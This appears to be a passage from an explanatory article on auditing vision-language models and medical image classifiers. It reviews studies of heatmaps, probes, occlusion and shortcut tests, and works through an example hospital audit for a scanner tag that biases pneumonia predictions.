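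A test of whether a model uses a picture can give different results depending on what replaces the picture. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) asked models to choose driving actions from pictures of the road. SmolVLM chose the same action for 90.3% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but for only 9.7% when there was no image. An auditor who tried only the grey rectangle would conclude that the model hardly used the picture, while one who only removed the picture would conclude the opposite.

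MiniCPM-V-4.5 never chose the same action with a blank picture, which suggests that it relied heavily on the road in the picture. But it chose the same action for 98.6% of frames when the picture came from a different scene. Many scenes may have the same correct action, so swapping pictures is most informative when the two pictures have different correct answers, as in the pairs that Shi and colleagues made.

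The auditor also needs to repeat the question with the original picture. Another model in the driving study, Kimi K3, was inconsistent on 79.2% of identical frames, so a changed action after a swap would be weak evidence that it had used the picture.

A model that answers questions about blank pictures may still use real ones. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 73% of questions about black, white or noisy pictures instead of declining. But when the researchers replaced a real picture with a similar wrong one, the model's answer changed in 86.8% of cases. That figure probably includes some answers that differed only in wording.

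These tests apply to the whole picture. To find out whether an answer depends on one region, an auditor still needs a deletion test, or the cite gap if the model cites boxes.

### Signals that flag errors better

Right answers may be easier to tell from wrong ones using a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Mann and colleagues trained probes to predict from a hidden state whether the answer was right, and compared them with other signals on POPE. The table shows the AUC for each.

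| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Confidence in the written answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The probes needed only one run of the model, but their advantage varied between tasks. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's own confidence beat the probe in three of six comparisons on two sets of general and text-reading questions. The details of the probe also matter. Another linear probe on LLaVA reached only 0.620 on POPE.

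These probes estimate whether an answer is right, not what evidence the model used. A horse classifier that relied on the source tag would usually be right, so a good probe would rate most of its answers as reliable.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) instead used probes to detect when a model hadn't used the image. They also asked the model each question without the image. If it gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the original answer suspect, and if it replied that it couldn't answer, they labelled the original answer image-based. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they paired differently worded versions of the same question whose answers had received different labels.

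A simple linear probe correctly labeled 72.2% of these answers in Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% in Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that compared the activations of matched examples reached 91.8% and 77.4%, but an auditor with a single answer has no matched example. The labels are also rough, because giving the same answer without the image doesn't prove that the model ignored the image when it had one.

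For models that write boxes, a disagreement between two locations from the same run can serve as a warning. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, developed this method:

1. Run the model on many phrases such as "the cup on the left". Save its hidden state just before it writes each box, along with the box.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the box from the hidden state. This needs no correct boxes, because the model's own boxes are the targets.
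3. For a new phrase, predict a box $r$ from the hidden state and compare it with the written box $b$.

The self-prediction residual is

$$u = 1 - \text{IoU}(r, b)$$

It is 0 if the boxes are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The method standardizes the residual and adds half of it to another error score.

The predicted boxes were correct for only 39% to 47% of phrases in three models, compared with 85% to 88% for the written boxes. But a rough location is enough to raise a warning when the written box is around a different object on the other side of the picture.

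Cui and colleagues tested the method on six models with 1,200 phrases from RefCOCOg. Adding the residual raised the AUC for detecting boxes on the wrong object by 0.026 to 0.049, depending on the score they added it to. If people reviewed the fifth of answers with the highest error scores, they would catch 60.7% of the wrong-object boxes, up from 50.5% without the residual. The share of all errors caught would hardly change, from 51.8% to 52.4%.

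The reviewers would therefore find different errors, but about the same number. With 100 wrong-object boxes and 150 other errors, those percentages mean they would catch about 10 more wrong-object boxes and 9 fewer of the other errors. This is an improvement if a loose box does little harm but a box on the wrong object does a lot, as when a robot uses the box to decide what to pick up.

The residual also partly measures how difficult the phrase is. When one model boxed the right object and another boxed the wrong one for the same phrase, the residual could be used to identify the model that was wrong in 60.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the residual only compares two locations, a low value doesn't rule out a shortcut such as the source tag.

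## What people catch with heatmaps and boxes

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* ranked the heatmap among the most essential things a diagnostic system could show them. One said it boosts confidence "because I can see what it saw". Several experiments have tested whether heatmaps help people judge a model, and the results are mostly discouraging.

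### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM heatmap for the classifier's prediction and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of birds. Participants believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

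A gap that small is almost useless in practice. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, it would be right on about 81% of the predictions that these participants believed. The study shows that the heatmaps did little to prevent misplaced trust, but it can't show that they caused it, because it had no group without heatmaps.

In a harder task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible species and had to pick the correct species. They chose correctly for 71.2% of the photographs that the classifier had got right, but for only 26.4% of those it had got wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

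Better heatmaps may not solve this. Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a network that adds up the values in each class's heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total, so its maps are exact by design. Participants could name BagNet's prediction by finding the hottest of four maps, but they succeeded for 50.4% of its right predictions and 30.0% of its wrong ones, because the leading classes had similar maps. With Grad-CAM, participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well the map located the object.

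### A shortcut that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some of the classifiers relied on a shortcut the researchers had planted in the training pictures. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

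Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. SmoothGrad makes heatmaps from gradients. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. The third lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. The table shows the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
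|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the shortcut model. Heatmaps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop anyone from deploying the model. The only group that clearly rejected it had both a warning and TCAV, and TCAV works only if somebody already suspects the right concept.

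Tests without participants help explain this. Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto every training image from one age group. They compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. When the tag was in the image, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81, so a reviewer who looked at tagged images could have seen the problem. On images without the tag, the heatmaps did not clearly reveal it. The heatmaps also failed when the shortcut was a blurred background, which has no outline for a heatmap to highlight.

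False alarms were common too. Heatmaps for normal classifiers that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in both cases, probably because it tends to mark sharp edges and a printed tag has many of them.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. However, it scores the explanation methods themselves, and people don't always notice differences that a program can measure.

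### Clinicians with a biased model

The participants in these studies were not experts in the task. Doctors might notice when a heatmap is in the wrong place, and Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2023, of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without a model's help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

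The clinicians then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

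| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians lost eleven points with the biased model, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of those points. The 95% interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians worse off than with no model.

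These heatmaps exposed the fault, and the clinicians had the training to know that collarbones don't show pneumonia, but many of them had no reason to look for such a fault. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants didn't know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patient demographics. They were much like the people whom Adebayo and colleagues had not warned. The trial didn't test whether a warning would have helped.

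Heatmaps look more useful when paired with written explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, which was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with only the suggestion, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The written explanations made participants rely too much on the model. Adding heatmaps reduced this effect, and the combination was the most useful of the four conditions.

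Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Good explanations helped participants when the model's suggestion was right but misled them when it was wrong. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants tended to agree when its explanation was one the radiologists had rated highly. In another, a poor explanation helped them reject a wrong suggestion. Explanations were therefore useful when their quality matched that of the answer, which is a different property from faithfulness.

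Other medical studies often don't compare heatmaps with showing the prediction alone. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM raised three radiologists' accuracy on 912 images from 96.7% to 99.9% and cut their reading time by about a quarter. But the radiologists always read the images without heatmaps first, so the gain includes the benefit of a second look. A heatmap also shows where the model suspects a tumour, which could help radiologists even if the heatmap didn't reflect the model's reasons.

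Where researchers have separated the effect of the heatmap from that of the model's prediction, most of the benefit came from the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

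Few studies seem to cover how people use the boxes that current vision-language models write. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested whether people could judge such a model's answers from its written explanations, with or without a score for the explanation's quality. Participants couldn't see the picture, so the results don't show how people use boxes.

### From radiologists' outlines to tested evidence

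Researchers had already questioned whether medical heatmaps were good enough to show to doctors. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods with a human benchmark on ten common conditions (Harvard Medical School, *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*). All seven located the conditions less well than radiologists did, according to Ridley in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind radiologists on small findings and those with complex shapes.

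That comparison measured location rather than dependence. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to avoid this by using only cases in which the model's answer demonstrably depended on the region that experts had marked:

1. Ask a model whether an X-ray shows a certain finding, and keep the questions it answers correctly.
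2. Use an image editor to remove the finding from the experts' box. Keep the question only if the answer changes.
3. Edit the rest of the X-ray instead. Keep the question only if the answer stays the same.

When six vision-language models answered directly, between 1.4% and 19.9% of questions passed all three steps, depending on the model and the collection of X-rays. Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of the questions in one collection correctly, but only 3.0% passed. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model could answer most of them correctly just by tending to say yes. As in any deletion test, some of the rejected answers may still have depended on the box.

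The researchers then tested eleven existing pointer methods and a new one, MedFocus, on the remaining 1,880 cases. The table shows the average IoU with the experts' boxes for some of these methods.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its evidence | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
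| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Attention weighted by gradients looks like the best of the older methods on two collections, but it marked nearly the entire X-ray, so it covered almost all of every expert box with very low precision. Its wins over Grad-CAM on both collections suggest that the other maps were very poor.

MedFocus hides one part of the anatomy at a time, such as the left lung or the heart, and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. It chooses from eleven regions defined in ImaGenome, which probably helped it on that dataset. On VinDr-CXR it was barely better than occlusion. Its output is at least easy for a doctor to check, because it names a body part instead of colouring a patch of the image.

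### When heatmaps have exposed shortcuts

Heatmaps have nevertheless led researchers to real faults, including the source tag on the horse photographs. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* cites DeGrave and colleagues, who combined heatmaps with image generators to examine classifiers that diagnosed COVID-19 from X-rays. They found that the classifiers used shortcuts instead of signs of the disease.

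Specialists made these discoveries while looking for faults, with time to compare many pictures and run further tests, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's study saw a handful of cases and had a diagnosis to make. Adebayo and colleagues likewise conclude that heatmaps can confirm a visible shortcut if the analyst already suspects it, chooses pictures that contain it and computes the map for the class the shortcut predicts.

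Looking at many pictures matters because a shortcut may show up in only a few. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a lung disease classifier and saw signs in nine of them that it was attending to image artefacts. At that rate, someone who looks at ten heatmaps has a 39% chance of seeing no such signs, while for someone who looks at 100 the chance is less than one in 10,000. The clinicians gave the heatmaps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, and a reader could not have told from that average that nine deserved a closer look. They reviewed only correctly classified pictures, so they did not see the misclassified ones, where a shortcut does the most visible harm.

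### An audit from pointer to test

Suppose a hospital wants to check a vision-language model before using it to look for pneumonia. Some of the hospital's X-rays carry a small tag showing they were taken with a portable scanner, which staff use mainly for very ill patients.

The auditor makes heatmaps for a few hundred X-rays, including some that the model got wrong, and sorts them by where the brightest area falls. In several dozen, it falls on the tag. This suggests that the model may use the tag but doesn't establish it, because heatmaps often mark tags that a model ignores. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* also shows that someone can alter an explanation map without changing the prediction.

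A testable hypothesis is that the tag makes the model more likely to answer "yes", whereas "the model looks at the tag" is too vague to test. If the hypothesis is right, covering the tag should turn some "yes" answers into "no", and adding it should do the reverse.

The auditor covers the tag and asks again, then does the same with an equal area in the opposite corner as a control. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of control matters. They blacked out regions that radiologists had marked in 452 cases and compared two controls of the same size, one in a far corner of the X-ray and the other usually in the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

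| Correct answers that changed | Marked region | Mirrored or similar region | Far corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| RAD-DINO classifier (no text) | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

For Qwen3-VL-32B, the marked region seems to matter by almost eight points with the corner control but only four with the mirrored control. But the mirrored control can be too strict, because some conditions affect both lungs, in which case the control may cover real evidence. For a tag in a corner, another corner is the natural control.

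When covering a region has little effect on a model's answers, the model may still be using that region or other parts of the image. RAD-DINO changed very few answers when the researchers covered the marked region. But when they swapped in another patient's X-ray, it changed 59.5% of its correct answers if the new X-ray had the opposite diagnosis, compared with 17.7% if it had the same diagnosis. The model was using the X-rays, but its answers seldom depended on one marked box.

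**Alter the suspected shortcut.** Next, the auditor pastes the tag onto X-rays that don't have one and that the model calls negative. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious score for this test:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{pictures that switch to the shortcut's class when it is added}}{\text{pictures without the shortcut that the model puts in another class}}$$

They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut they tried. Pasting a blank label of the same size onto the same X-rays gives a control. The hospital's results might look like this:

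| Change to the X-ray | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Tag covered | 30% of "yes" answers |
| Opposite corner covered | 4% of "yes" answers |
| Tag added | 45% of "no" answers |
| Blank label added | 3% of "no" answers |

The model clearly uses the tag but doesn't rely on it alone. Most "yes" answers stayed "yes" without the tag, and the score of 0.45 lies between the two thresholds. The hospital could remove the tags from the X-rays before running the model, then repeat the audit in case the model relies on another cue instead.

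Auditors need to test many cases, because small samples can't support conclusions about which evidence a model used. In the deletion test by Lotfinia and colleagues, Mistral-Small-4-119B gave only 25 correct answers. Covering the marked region changed 40.0% of them (95% interval 21.4% to 61.9%), an effect no larger than that of the controls. MedGemma-1.5-4B gave 373 correct answers, and its interval was narrower, from 28.1% to 39.6%.

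The sample also needs X-rays without pneumonia. In the 452 cases with marked regions, every finding was present, and a language model that received no X-rays answered 91.8% correctly. LLaVA-Med-7B, which received the X-rays, answered "yes" to every question.

Only reading the pointers may require access to the model's internals:

| Step | Access to internals | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the pointers | Needed for attention and gradient maps, but not for occlusion or written boxes | One run per picture with internals, 65 for an 8 by 8 occlusion map, and a reviewer's time |
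| Form a hypothesis | No | Time from someone who knows the pictures and how the hospital made them |
| Delete the region and a control | No | Three runs per picture, including the original |
| Alter the shortcut | No | Three runs per picture, plus the editing |
| Repeat | No | Multiplies the runs, and the editing if a person does it by hand |

With 200 tagged and 200 untagged X-rays, the two tests take 1,200 runs. At the speed *AnswerMap* reported for occlusion on a four-billion-parameter model, that is about half a minute of computing. The experts' work takes longer, and it also limits what the audit can find, because the auditor tests only the cues that somebody thought of. *Mask of Truth* similarly criticizes methods for detecting bias in medical images because they often rely on knowing the bias beforehand.

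A hospital could also test its reviewers by planting a shortcut in a copy of the model and seeing whether they find it without being warned about it. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one study with 50 online participants, but radiologists would cost far more.
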